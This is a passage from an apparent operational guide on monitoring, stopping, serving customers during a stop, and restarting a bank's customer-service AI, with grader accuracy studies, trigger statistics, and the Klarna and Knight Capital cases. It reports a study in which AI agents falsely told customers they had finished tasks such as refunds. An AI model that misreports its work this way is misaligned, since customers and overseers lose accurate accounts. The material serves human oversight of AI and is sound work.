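| Automated grader | Familiar kinds of error, in every conversation | Errors that look normal or span several replies | Minutes |
| Complaints | Harm that customers can see | Errors that customers never notice | Days or weeks |
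| Repeat contacts | Tasks the AI wrongly said it had finished | Customers who gave up or believed a wrong answer | Days |
| Staff reports | Odd cases, in detail | The 60% of contacts that never reach staff | Minutes to hours |
| Action logs | Actions that break a rule | Anything the AI only said | Seconds |

Most of these checks would miss the wrong transfer fee. Customers don't know the fee is wrong, so few complain or come back. Quoting a fee isn't recorded as an action. A grader that checks answers against the bank's document store will pass the fee because the store still lists last year's. The morning test questions could catch the error, as could an employee who happens to know the new fee or a reviewer who checks transcripts against the current fee table.

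Repeat contacts are a better sign of unfinished work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. In nearly half of the failed airline and retail tasks, the AI told the customer it had done something, such as issue a refund, when it hadn't. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, the figure was 3%. A bank could probably get some of the same benefit by showing every completed action in its app, where customers would notice a missing one the same day.

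Action logs are the most dependable signal for what an agent does. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 simulated conversations in which an AI could change bookings and orders. Two people checked 120 of them and found 11 changes that the policy forbade. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether a change should have happened with whether the log showed one. The rule relied on test materials that specified which requests called for a change, and a bank would have to write that down for each type of request. The rule also missed 25 cases in which a change was due but the AI got its content or timing wrong. A bank's AI would make this kind of error if it froze the wrong one of a customer's two cards.

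An automatic check can also make the wrong decision if it receives incomplete information. In one of Im's conversations, a checker blocked a legitimate change because the software passed it only the first 800 characters of each message, and the order's status began at character 950.

### How well automated graders find errors

An automated grader is a language model that marks conversations against written criteria. According to Greenberg Traurig, the OCC's framework mentions such graders as one way of testing AI. To set a trigger, a bank needs to know what share of real errors its grader finds and how often it flags conversations without errors. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute when errors are rare. At the example bank, a grader that passed every conversation would be right 99.8% of the time but would find no errors.

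Several published figures are of this less useful kind. In *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging*, Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026) tested 22 mostly low-cost models on real calls from Dialpad, which sells contact-centre software. The best models correctly answered about 88% of yes-or-no questions on service quality and on whether the agent had followed a required step. At NatWest, Atreya and colleagues found that their grader agreed with the bank's experts 79% to 92% of the time on content, such as accuracy and compliance, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration, which isn't far above guessing for a yes-or-no mark.

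*CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 318 generated contact-centre conversations containing deliberate rule breaches, chosen because an AI judge had missed them. Depending on the industry, GPT-5 found 78% to 84% of the breaches, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 82% to 90%, and Gemini 3 Pro found 91% to 95%. Newer models may well do better, and ordinary breaches are probably easier to spot. Small models are cheaper to run on every call, but those tested in *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) missed 19% to 26% of the true violations in a set of real calls, even after training for the task.

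A grader can notice a fault without triggering any action. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined a food-ordering assistant using generated test conversations. In one batch of 100, the automatic pass-or-fail check flagged none of the 23 defects confirmed by human review. In a set of 220 conversations, the grader wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but the check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, so the notes had no effect. The grader also had only three categories to mark, and it filed almost every fault in the shopping cart or the order confirmation under "brand voice". A bank that relies on a grader should make sure that a bad mark reaches someone who can stop the AI.

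Graders can be too lenient or too strict, and a better model doesn't always fix this. The smaller graders in Im's study passed at least 9 of the 11 forbidden changes, and the strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6. When given the policy document, GPT-5.6 Sol caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that people had judged entirely correct. The grader in *PROBE* (2026) caught 38 of the 42 violations that people found, but it also flagged 121 others that they didn't consider violations.

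Graders do better when they have something specific to check. The grader in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) had notes on what each task required, and it scored 0.84 to 0.92 for agreement with a human rater, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The grader in *DialFork* (2026) was calibrated on human judgments and agreed with annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. This suggests giving a bank's grader the current fee table, taken from a source other than the AI's own document store.

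Even a fairly accurate grader is a poor trigger for a stop. Suppose the example bank's grader flags 80% of conversations with serious errors and 10% of those without. On a normal day, it flags 19 conversations with serious errors and about 1,198 without. If a fault raises the error rate to 2%, it flags 192 with serious errors and 1,176 without. The total rises by only 12%, which could easily also happen because customers are asking about different things. People have to read some of the conversations to determine the cause.

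### Reading 200 conversations a day

The fault raises the number of serious errors from 24 a day to 240. A reviewer reads 200 of the day's conversations, chosen at random. On average, these contain 200 × 0.002 = 0.4 serious errors on a normal day and 4 during the fault. The actual count varies by chance. Under the Poisson distribution, if the average is *λ*, the chance of finding exactly *k* errors is *λ*^*k* × *e*^(−*λ*) / *k*!.

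With an average of 0.4 errors a day, the reviewer finds none on 67.0% of normal days, one on 26.8%, two on 5.4% and three or more on 0.8%. If three errors in a day are the trigger, the bank will have about three false alarms a year. If a fault raises the average to 4, the chances of finding none, one or two are 1.8%, 7.3% and 14.7%, or 23.8% together. With the same trigger, the bank therefore has about a 76% chance of detecting the fault on its first day and a 94% chance of detecting it by the end of the second.

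| Conversations read each day | Trigger | False alarms a year | Fault caught on first day | Reading time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 2 errors | 6 | 59% | 5 hours |
| 200 at random | 2 errors | 22 | 91% | 10 hours |
| 200 at random | 3 errors | 3 | 76% | 10 hours |
| 200 at random | 4 errors | 0.3 | 57% | 10 hours |
| 400 at random | 4 errors | 3 | 96% | 20 hours |
| 200 at random | 2 errors on one topic | 1 or 2 | 88%, if one topic has all the extra errors | 10 hours |
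| 200 that the grader flagged | 10 errors | Fewer than 1 | Over 99%, if the grader finds 80% of errors | 10 hours |

Lowering the trigger takes no extra reading time but causes many more false alarms. Reading more transcripts improves detection without that increase. At three minutes a transcript, reading 200 occupies one employee for a ten-hour day, and reading 400 occupies two of the seven employees the bank can spare. Reading all 12,000 would take 60 people, more than the bank's entire customer-service staff.

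Three minutes per transcript may be too low an estimate. Reviewers in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) took roughly 24 to 36 minutes per case. They were scoring a dozen measures and comparing each conversation with an ideal version, so someone looking only for serious errors should be much faster. But if checking fees and logs raised the average to ten minutes, reviewing 200 transcripts would take more than three people.

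Stopping the system after two errors on the same topic takes little extra work and improves detection. If conversations were spread evenly over twenty topics, two unrelated errors would rarely fall on the same one, so a same-topic pair is strong evidence of a fault, even though two errors of any kind are not. This trigger does much worse if the fault affects every topic equally, catching it on the first day only about 30% of the time. The bank can use it alongside the trigger at three errors.

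Targeted review can do better still. In 200 conversations flagged by the grader described above, there are about 3 serious errors on a normal day and 28 during the fault, so a trigger of ten serious errors separates the two almost perfectly. But if the grader detected only one in ten of the new errors, as might happen with an incorrect fee that looks normal, the chance of catching the fault on the first day would fall to about 14%, so some of the conversations reviewed should still be chosen at random.

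How conversations are chosen for human review makes a large difference. Advani trained simple word-counting programs on known cases of an AI falsely reporting success. These programs found four to eight times as many such cases as the best AI grader when both flagged the same number of conversations. Sending people the conversations a grader is least certain about is less promising. In *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, reviewing the least certain 30% of calls raised the share of violating calls detected from 84.7% to only 87.4%, because the models were confident about many of their mistakes.

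Random reading is also slow. A reviewer who works steadily through the day finds the third error after seven and a half hours on average, by which time the system has made about 180 serious errors. Random reading is therefore better suited to catching what the other signals have missed than to being the first check.

The calculation assumes that the bank knows its normal error rate and that reviewers notice every serious error they read, but they will miss some. Reviewers reading 200 conversations a day would find only about 12 errors in a month, so the estimate of the normal rate could easily be wrong by a third. If the true rate were 0.4%, a trigger at three errors would cause 17 false alarms a year. Using several triggers also adds false alarms. Ten independent triggers that each gave three a year would produce 30, and staff would soon learn to ignore them.

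A daily count is a poor way to detect slow drift, and a weekly total helps. Meghji's worst case was a model making thousands of slightly wrong decisions a day for months, unnoticed because nobody was measuring. The reviewer's 1,400 transcripts a week normally average 2.8 serious errors, or 0.2%, and a trigger at seven gives about one false alarm a year. If the error rate rose to 0.6%, the weekly total would reach the trigger in about 73% of weeks.

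### Rules and judgement

The example bank's list of triggers might look like this.

| Trigger | Effect | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| A payment with no matching confirmation from the customer | Automatic stop | Payments |
| Another customer's data in a conversation | Required stop | The whole service |
| No handoff for a customer in danger | Required stop | That use case |
| Two serious errors on one topic in the day's random sample | Required stop | The topic |
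| Three serious errors of any kind in the day's random sample | Required stop, unless the duty officer records a reason | Whatever the errors have in common |
| Failed handoffs above 5% in an hour, and at least ten | Required stop | The channel where they fail |
| One wrong fee that an employee has confirmed | Permitted stop | The topic |
| Complaints or repeat contacts on a topic at twice the usual weekly level | Permitted stop | The topic |

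A separate stop condition covers fees, in line with the suggestion in Legal 500 that banks may want controls that catch false statements about fees.

The trigger at three errors needs the most judgement, because the count alone doesn't show whether the errors are related. On the three or so days a year when it is a false alarm, the reviewer will probably have found unrelated errors, such as a wrong fee, a missed fraud report and a mistaken repayment date. Switching off three topics would then achieve little, and the duty officer could reasonably have someone read another hundred conversations first. If all three errors involve the same help page, the officer doesn't need to wait for that extra reading.

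Staff should have more discretion to stop the AI than to keep it running. They may stop it before any trigger trips. Only the duty officer may delay a required stop, and only for the trigger at three. The officer must write down why, and the stop goes ahead after an hour unless the extra reading has found no sign of a fault.

No study seems to have examined how late banks act when they rely on judgement alone, so the case against doing so rests on practitioners' opinions and on what staff can see at the time. Duffus told American Banker that an AI may make very small changes in how it deals with each customer, which grow over time into something that worries the bank. Someone who compares each day with the day before may never see a difference large enough to act on. Waiting also feels prudent when no rule applies. If a reviewer finds three errors on Tuesday, the natural response is to wait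 for Wednesday's results, but another day of the fault means 216 more serious errors than normal. The bank can set the threshold at three errors in advance, when staff are not under pressure to keep the queue moving.

Even with a written limit on serious errors, someone must decide whether each error is serious. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, two people independently read the same 80 conversations, and one found defects in 15 while the other found them in 9. A reviewer who knows that one more serious error will close a topic also has a reason to call the next error minor. The bank can reduce this incentive by counting doubtful cases as serious and by having reviewers submit each rating before they see the day's total.

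## Serving customers during a stop, repairing harm and restarting

On a normal day, the example bank's AI transfers 480 customers an hour to staff. A stop sends many more customers to staff, so a weakness in the transfer process that usually delays a few customers can affect hundreds.

### When a customer must reach a person

An AI should hand a customer over to a person if the customer asks for one, may be in danger, or wants something the AI isn't allowed to do. It should also hand over anyone who reports fraud, disputes a transaction or makes a complaint, because the bank may have a legal deadline to respond whether or not the AI understood the message. Some EU customers also have a legal right to speak to a person. For everyone else, two failed attempts at the same request is a reasonable limit. Software outside the AI should count the failed attempts, since a model that has misunderstood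 a customer may also misjudge whether it has helped.

Complaints in the CFPB's 2023 chatbot report illustrate what happens without such rules. A chat service promised one customer a dispute and a conditional credit within 48 hours, but nobody had opened the dispute. The next agent promised to open it but couldn't give a case number, and after another 48 hours it still hadn't appeared. Another person wanted to contest a debt with a company where they had no account, and the chat kept telling them to log in. A third was stuck in a chat loop on the day a card payment was due and expected a late fee.

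These cases are old and mostly involve simpler chatbots, and people who complain to a regulator are not typical customers. But a better language model would not have fixed the missing case number or the login page that blocked someone without an account. The bank's case system should issue a number at every handoff, and people should have at least one way to reach staff without logging in.

More recent systems pass on much more information. Commonwealth Bank of Australia uses an AI agent to sort incoming requests, and when the agent sends a sensitive conversation to an employee, it stays in the background and supplies summaries and possible replies, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*. Commonwealth Bank's subsidiary Bankwest (2026) transfers the full conversation with an AI summary, hides card numbers in the chat, and estimates the customer's mood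 from their wording. Commonwealth Bank also tells callers when they are dealing with AI and offers them other channels, according to CommBank. These accounts come from the companies themselves and describe features more than results.

The AI's summary saves the employee reading time, but it can repeat the mistake that made the handoff necessary. If the AI mistook a fraud report for a general question, its summary will describe a general question. The employee also needs the customer's own words, the reason for the handoff, and a list, taken from the logs, of what the AI did or tried to do.

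Suggested replies carry a similar risk. If the tool that drafts them uses the same document store as the customer-facing AI, an employee who takes over a conversation about transfers abroad may quote last year's fee a second time. A topic stop should therefore cover the staff's tool as well.

### The queue during a full stop

During a full stop, 1,200 contacts an hour go to staff who can handle 550, so the backlog grows by 650 an hour and reaches 1,300 customers after two hours. When the AI returns, staff can handle 70 contacts an hour beyond their normal work, so clearing the backlog takes 1,300 / 70 = 18.6 working hours, nearly two full days. If staff answer in order of arrival, the last person to join before the restart waits almost two and a half hours.

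A partial stop is far easier for staff to handle. If the bank switches off the AI for topics that make up 10% of the contacts the AI resolves, staff would receive 552 contacts an hour, and the queue would reach only 20 contacts by the end of a ten-hour day.

The calculation assumes that nobody gives up, that customers arrive at a steady rate, and that every contact takes an employee six minutes. In practice, some customers do give up. If a third did, the backlog would grow by only 250 an hour, but the bank wouldn't know whether the 400 who left each hour wanted the opening hours or had lost a card. Some would also try again later and add to the load. Six minutes may be too long, because the questions the AI normally resolves are probably the easier ones, or too short, if staff lose their summaries and suggested replies in the same stop.

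The bank can shorten the recovery by offering waiting customers the AI again once it is back. If the AI resolves its usual 60% of cases, only 520 of the 1,300 customers will still need an employee, and staff can clear those in about seven and a half hours. The bank should let customers decline the AI, since someone who has waited two hours for a person may reasonably not want it.

### What can replace the AI

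Duffus and May argue that a kill switch has no practical use if managers won't disable a failing system because essential work would stop with it. They list manual processing, fallback rules, reduced functions and alternative systems as ways to keep that work going. The table compares four fallbacks at the example bank during a two-hour full stop. The number of reserves and the shares that the menu and the earlier version resolve are assumptions.

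| Fallback | Waiting after two hours | Time to clear | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,300 | 18.6 hours | Urgent cases wait with the rest |
| 20 trained reserve staff | 900 | 12.9 hours, or 3.3 if the reserves stay | Skills and logins go out of date |
| Call-back after closing time | 1,300, but not on hold | 2.4 hours of overtime for all 55 staff | Too late for urgent cases |
| Fixed menu that resolves 40% of contacts | 340 | 4.9 hours | Handles only questions the bank foresaw |
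| Earlier version of the AI that resolves 50% | 100 | 1.4 hours | May have the same fault |

To avoid a backlog with reserve staff alone, the bank would need 65 more people, which is more than its whole customer-service team. Reserve staff must also still be able to do the work. *The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails* (2026), an opinion article in the Mail & Guardian, distinguishes human override from operational fallback for this reason. If operators no longer practise a task by hand, switching off the AI may only remove an ability they depend on. The article discusses power grids, but a branch employee who last answered a fee question two years ago would have the same difficulty.

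Calling customers back saves them from waiting on the line, but it doesn't reduce the work for staff. Banks also tell customers to distrust unexpected calls about their accounts, so the bank should show the call-back appointment and a reference number in its app to let customers check that the caller is genuine.

A fixed menu of pages and forms is cheap and predictable. To prevent any backlog at the example bank, it would have to resolve 54% of contacts, which seems a lot to expect. It may be most useful for sorting contacts by urgency. If 5% of them, or 60 an hour, concern lost cards or suspected fraud, the menu could put these first in the queue and staff could answer all of them almost immediately.

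Returning to an earlier version of the AI leaves the smallest queue if the new version introduced the fault. It would not correct the wrong transfer fee, because both versions would read the same document store. The bank also has to keep the old version working, and the supplier may have withdrawn the model.

Two mediocre fallbacks can be enough when combined. With both the fixed menu and the 20 reserves, 720 contacts an hour reach staff who can handle 750, so no queue forms.

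### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

Commonwealth Bank's experience in 2025 suggests that a bank can easily misjudge how many staff it needs. In June it began using a voice bot that asks callers what they want and passes them to a specialist where appropriate, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. In July the bank announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs. It said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*.

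The Finance Sector Union's *WIN*, which gives the employees' side, reports that calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank withdrew the cuts. A spokesperson told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that the bank's assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. The bank apologised and let the 45 employees stay, move to another job in the bank or take the redundancy payment.

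The bank didn't say the bot had failed. Both sides' figures could be right, since a bot can take 2,000 calls a week while total calls rise for other reasons. The union had an interest in the dispute, but The Nightly, citing the Australian Financial Review, also reported that the bank had to concede calls had risen. According to the union, managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that the increase would last for months. The claimed saving also looks small for 45 jobs. Even at half an hour each, 2,000 calls would take 1,000 hours a week, enough work for about 27 people before allowing for breaks and holidays.

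Commonwealth Bank needed overtime and team leaders to cope with a rise in calls while the bot was working. A bank would want the same reserves during a stop, but they won't be available if they are already in use. At the example bank, team leaders who answer phones also stop watching for faults.

The bank has kept using AI since then. In July 2026, Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts* relayed a Bloomberg report that a Johannesburg outsourcing company had cut hundreds of jobs supporting the bank's chat service as AI took over more of the work. In May, the bank's chief executive, Matt Comyn, wrote that smaller teams would do some of the bank's work, according to The Straits Times' *Top Australia bank CEO says AI will mean smaller teams*. Willing (2026) reported in *CommBank Invests AU$140MN in Human Support for Complex Customer Service Needs* that the bank is also spending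 A$140 million on branches, phone and digital service, including specialist teams for complex cases.

The more customer contacts an AI system resolves, the harder it is to replace during a stop. If it resolves a share *r* of contacts, stopping it completely multiplies the number of contacts that reach staff by 1/(1 − *r*). At the example bank, where *r* is 60%, the multiplier is 2.5. In May 2026, Commonwealth Bank resolved about 84.6% of self-service messaging interactions within the messaging channel, according to iTnews. If none of those needed an employee, the multiplier for that channel would be 6.5. A bank that reduces its staff as *r* rises therefore needs to keep improving its fallback, even if its AI makes fewer mistakes.

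### Klarna's return to human agents

Klarna is best known for letting shoppers pay later, but its main subsidiary is an authorised bank under Swedish supervision, according to Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*. In its first month, Klarna's AI assistant held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's service chats. OpenAI, which supplied the model, said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents.

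In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and ended up with "lower quality". He wanted customers always to have the option of speaking to a person. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), which carried the interview, describes a pilot, then with two people, in which employees log in and work remotely, much as Uber drivers do. Klarna hoped that these employees would eventually replace its few thousand outsourced agents.

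Klarna's AI assistant took on more work after the supposed reversal, which many accounts wrongly treat as the company giving up on AI. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Klarna was "very much still AI-first" and, apart from freelance service agents, was still not replacing employees who left. By November the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time employees and had saved $60 million, Siemiatkowski said in Observer's *Klarna’s First Public Earnings Report* (2025).

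Siemiatkowski's complaint about quality still deserves attention because he had every reason to praise the system. It also shows the limits of satisfaction scores, which had been no different for the AI than for people. Klarna created its flexible workforce for everyday service, but people who can log in from home at short notice would also suit a bank that needs reserve staff for a stop. They would need regular shifts to stay in practice.

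### Finding and repairing the harm

Once the faulty part is off and customers have another way to get help, the bank has to deal with those who already received wrong answers, starting by preserving the evidence. Greenberg Traurig, in its advice on the OCC framework, recommends keeping enough to reconstruct important outputs and actions, including inputs, sources, tool calls, approvals, overrides and system changes. Engineers can destroy some of this while fixing the fault. If they delete last year's fee table from the document store without saving a copy, the bank may be unable to show which customers' answers came from it. The bank should copy the documents, instructions and settings before anyone changes them, suspend any automatic deletion of logs, and ask the supplier to do the same.

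According to Legal 500, the OCC suggests that after an AI error a bank may identify everyone affected, assess each person's harm, and have someone independent verify that the repairs are complete. Suppose the example bank's AI quoted the old transfer fee for two full days. At 36 conversations an hour, it gave the wrong fee to 720 customers and then closed their conversations. It also handed over 24 conversations an hour about transfers abroad, and may have quoted the old fee before doing so. If the bank searched only the conversations the AI resolved, it could miss another 480 affected customers.

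Searching conversations by the document the system used is more reliable than searching by keyword, because customers phrase the same question in different ways. The logs should record which text the system retrieved for each answer, so the bank can list every conversation that used the old table. Customers who weren't logged in are harder to reach, so the bank may have to put a notice for them on the transfer page.

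The remedy depends on what each customer did next. If the old fee was lower, customers who went ahead paid more than the AI had quoted. The bank can match its list with the payment records and refund the difference without waiting for claims. Some of these customers may have suffered a further loss, such as an overdraft charge after the larger fee left their account short. If the old fee was higher, some customers will have used another company, and the bank can learn of their loss only by asking them.

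A correction should state the wrong fee, the right one, the amount of any refund and how to report other losses. An employee should approve the text, and the bank should send it through the app or another channel customers trust, since a message about an unexpected refund looks like a scam. Customers harmed by the stop itself deserve the same treatment. If someone missed a card payment because they spent the last two hours of the due date in a queue, the bank should cancel the late fee.

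Checking 1,200 customers by hand at three minutes each would take 60 hours, or six people for a day. The example bank has only seven people to spare, and they can't work on the backlog while checking. Automatic matching can reduce the manual work, but someone outside the team should check the result by reading a sample of the conversations it left out and confirming that refunds have reached the accounts.

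### When the bank must report the incident

None of the main incident-reporting rules in the EU, the United States or Singapore was written for a chatbot that gives wrong answers while running normally. The OCC's framework adds no reporting deadline. Whether a bank must report therefore depends on general definitions of a technology incident, and stopping the chatbot is sometimes more likely to meet those definitions than the wrong answers are.

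Under the EU's DORA, an incident must compromise the security of the bank's systems and harm its data or services. It is "major", and so reportable, if it affects critical services and passes at least two of six thresholds. (A malicious intrusion that could cause data losses can qualify without a second threshold.) Delegated Regulation 2024/1772 sets the thresholds:

- more than 10% of the customers who use the affected service, or more than 100,000 customers, with separate limits for transactions and business partners
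- a duration of more than 24 hours, or more than two hours of downtime in systems that support critical or important functions
- effects in at least two member states
- costs and losses above €100,000
- damage to reputation, such as press coverage or repeated complaints from different customers
- harm to data that affects the bank's objectives or its ability to comply with the law

The wrong transfer fee is a doubtful case. Nobody broke into anything, but an out-of-date table could count as a failure of data integrity. If it does and the service is critical, two days of wrong answers exceed the limit on duration, and repeated complaints could meet the other threshold. The share of customers affected depends on how the bank defines the service, because the 1,200 who may have read the fee are 5% of the two days' contacts but include everyone who asked about transfers abroad.

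A full stop of more than two hours passes two thresholds more clearly, because it affects every customer who uses the AI and counts as downtime. The bank would have to report it if the AI supports a critical or important function and the fallback doesn't keep the service available. The bank must then notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must send an intermediate report within 72 hours and a final report within a month of the intermediate one. If a major incident affects customers' financial interests, the bank must tell those customers without undue delay.

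The US rule, in force since 2022, gives a bank 36 hours to notify its regulator after it determines that a "notification incident" has occurred. The incident must actually harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information, and must materially disrupt the bank's business or be reasonably likely to, for example by preventing it from serving a material portion of its customers. Charging a few hundred people the wrong fee would almost certainly not qualify, but shutting the AI system down completely for a day with no fallback might.

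Singapore has the shortest deadline. Under MAS's binding notice on technology risk, a bank must notify MAS within one hour of discovering a malfunction or security incident that has a severe and widespread effect on its operations or materially affects its service to customers. The bank must also submit a report on the cause within 14 days. A malfunction here means the failure of a critical system, so a chatbot that keeps running but misquotes a fee probably falls outside the rule.

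| Event at the example bank | EU (DORA) | United States | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong transfer fee for two days | Arguable | Almost certainly not | Probably not |
| Full stop for over two hours, no fallback | Yes, if the AI supports a critical function | Possibly, if disruption is material | Yes, if the AI is a critical system and the effect is material |
| Customers see each other's data | Probably, if other thresholds are also passed | Possibly; separate guidance on customer data applies | Probably, if the effect is material |
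| First deadline | 4 hours from classification, at most 24 from awareness | 36 hours from determination | 1 hour from discovery |

A data leak can also start a separate process. EU data protection law normally allows 72 hours to notify the data protection authority.

Singapore's notice also limits unscheduled downtime for each critical system to four hours in any twelve months. If a bank classified its customer-service AI as critical, two long stops could put it in breach, which would give managers a reason to leave a faulty system running. A fallback that keeps the service available would reduce the problem. The bank should agree with MAS whether the system is critical before the first stop.

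The three deadlines start at different moments, so the duty officer should record when someone first saw the fault, when the bank confirmed it and when the bank judged how serious it was. If any of these times is unclear, calling the supervisor early has little downside, while a bank that waits to be certain may miss the one-hour deadline.

### Deciding to restart

At the example bank, the operations director decides when to restart the whole service. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, voluntary practices that US agencies published in October 2026 advise organisations that train and test AI agents to resume only when leadership is satisfied. The director still needs criteria for making that judgement, especially with 1,300 customers waiting.

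The restart record should state the cause, what engineers changed, who tested the change, and whether the bank has saved its list of affected customers. Refunds can follow after the restart. Someone other than the engineer who made the repair should test it. If nobody has found the cause, good test results are weaker evidence that the repair worked, because the fault may appear only under conditions that the test didn't reproduce.

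A test that finds no serious errors sets an upper limit on the error rate but doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent conversations contain no serious error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Reviewers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it is below the example bank's normal 0.2%, they need about 1,500 conversations with no serious error.

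A bank using that test would usually keep a fully repaired AI switched off. With serious errors back to the normal rate of exactly 0.2% of conversations, the AI has only a 5% chance of getting through 1,500 without one. It makes more sense to test whether the fault has gone. The general fault in the earlier example raised the error rate to 2%, and ruling that out takes far fewer conversations.

| Test | Rate it rules out | Reading time | Chance that a repaired AI passes |
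|---|---|---|---|
| 150 conversations, no serious error | 2% | 7.5 hours | 74% |
| 240 conversations, at most one | 2% | 12 hours | 92% |
| 1,500 conversations, none | 0.2% | 75 hours | 5% |

The second test is probably the best of the three for restarting the whole service. Seven people could finish it in under two hours. The bank would still not know whether the rate was back to 0.2%, but it could find out from the daily samples after the restart.

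A repair to a single topic needs less testing. The old fee table made nearly every answer about transfers abroad wrong, so 50 varied questions answered without an error would be strong evidence that the repair had worked. For payments, ruling out an unauthorised payment in one conversation in 10,000 would take 30,000 test conversations. Only software could check that many, by comparing each payment with the customer's confirmation in the log.

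The formula also requires the test conversations to be independent and to resemble real ones. Fifteen hundred rewordings of one question are closer to one test repeated many times than to 1,500 separate tests. Testers should draw on past conversations across all topics, including those that went wrong, and add new ones that the engineers didn't see while making the repair.

Banks often restore a system in stages, so that any remaining fault affects few people. After a full stop, however, the queue keeps growing during the early stages. The example bank's staff can keep up only if the AI resolves at least 650 contacts an hour, which is 90% of its usual work. An hour with the AI serving a tenth of customers adds 578 people to the queue, and another hour with it serving half adds 290 more. As the queue grew, the director would be tempted to skip the stages.

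If the bank keeps the fallback (the fixed menu and the 20 reserves) running until the last stage, staff can cope even while the AI serves nobody, which removes most of the pressure. The bank could then give the AI a tenth of customers for the first hour, then half of them for the next two hours, with reviewers reading conversations as they finish. Payments should come back last, with an employee approving each one at first.

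For the first two days after the restart, the bank could require a stop at two serious errors, instead of three, in the daily sample of 200. That would catch a remaining fault sooner but cause more false alarms, which is acceptable for two days while the reserves are still available.

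## Writing the procedures and keeping them current

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million after a faulty software update. Meghji cited a somewhat lower figure. The most detailed account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

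### What Knight had not written down

Knight sent orders to the stock exchanges through a program that ran on eight servers. In the last days of July, Knight installed new code on them in stages, and a technician missed one server. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete. That left nothing to stop Power Peg, and Knight never retested it after the move.

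From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, Knight's systems sent a group of staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to find the problem. But Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the market opened, 212 customer orders set off the old Power Peg function, which turned them into four million trades in 45 minutes. Senior staff saw the firm's holdings growing, but their monitoring screen didn't display the limits, so staff had to know the limits already. Engineers looked for the cause while the system kept trading. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

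The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have exposed the missed server, and that a procedure for monitoring the e-mails could have prevented the event. Knight also had no procedures to guide staff during a malfunction. The SEC said it needed "clear guidance for its technology personnel as to when to disconnect" a system. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under a rule on brokers' access to the markets, according to the SEC (2013).

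The SEC wrote this with hindsight, and a second technician might also have missed the eighth server. Its point about disconnecting is harder to dispute. The engineers reasonably suspected the recent update, and removing the new code would have done no harm if they had disconnected the system first. For the same reason, a bank's procedure should require staff to stop the system before they diagnose the problem.

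### The nine documents

No regulator requires all nine documents for an ordinary customer-service chatbot, but general rules on technology and consumer protection cover parts of several of them. The last column applies to a chatbot that is not high-risk under the EU's AI Act.

| Document | What it must contain | Required or good practice |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry | Owner, supplier, model version, tools, whether the system is live, links to the other documents | MAS expects it from October 2027; DORA requires an inventory of technology in general |
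| Permitted-use statement | What the AI may do, must refuse and must hand over | Good practice |
| Authority table | Who may stop and restart each part, at each hour | Good practice; useful evidence for a UK senior manager |
| Monitoring procedure | Who checks which signals, how often, and the triggers | Good practice, though the UK Consumer Duty requires monitoring of outcomes |
| Stop procedure | Steps, roles, time limits and checks | Good practice; DORA requires response plans for technology incidents |
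| Fallback plan | Who serves customers, in what order, with which logins | DORA requires response and recovery plans; other countries have general continuity rules |
| Stop log | Times, reason, people told, versions in force | DORA requires a record of technology incidents; otherwise good practice |
| Restart record | Cause, repair, test results, who decided | Good practice |
| Training record | Who practised which version of a procedure, and when | Good practice |

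The permitted-use statement is the easiest to write badly. Greenberg Traurig recommends putting a system's purpose and boundaries "in testable terms", including when it must decline to answer or pass the matter on. "The AI gives accurate information about fees" isn't testable, because a reviewer can't tell from a conversation whether the AI has kept to it. A reviewer could check this version in a minute: "The AI quotes a fee only from the current fee table, and hands over if it can't find one."

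The inventory entry works best as a cover sheet for the procedures. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC suggests that a bank's inventory may link each system's boundaries to its owner, origin, autonomy, monitoring and continuity arrangements. An employee who opens the entry for transfers abroad should be able to click once to reach the page that explains how to stop the AI system from handling that topic.

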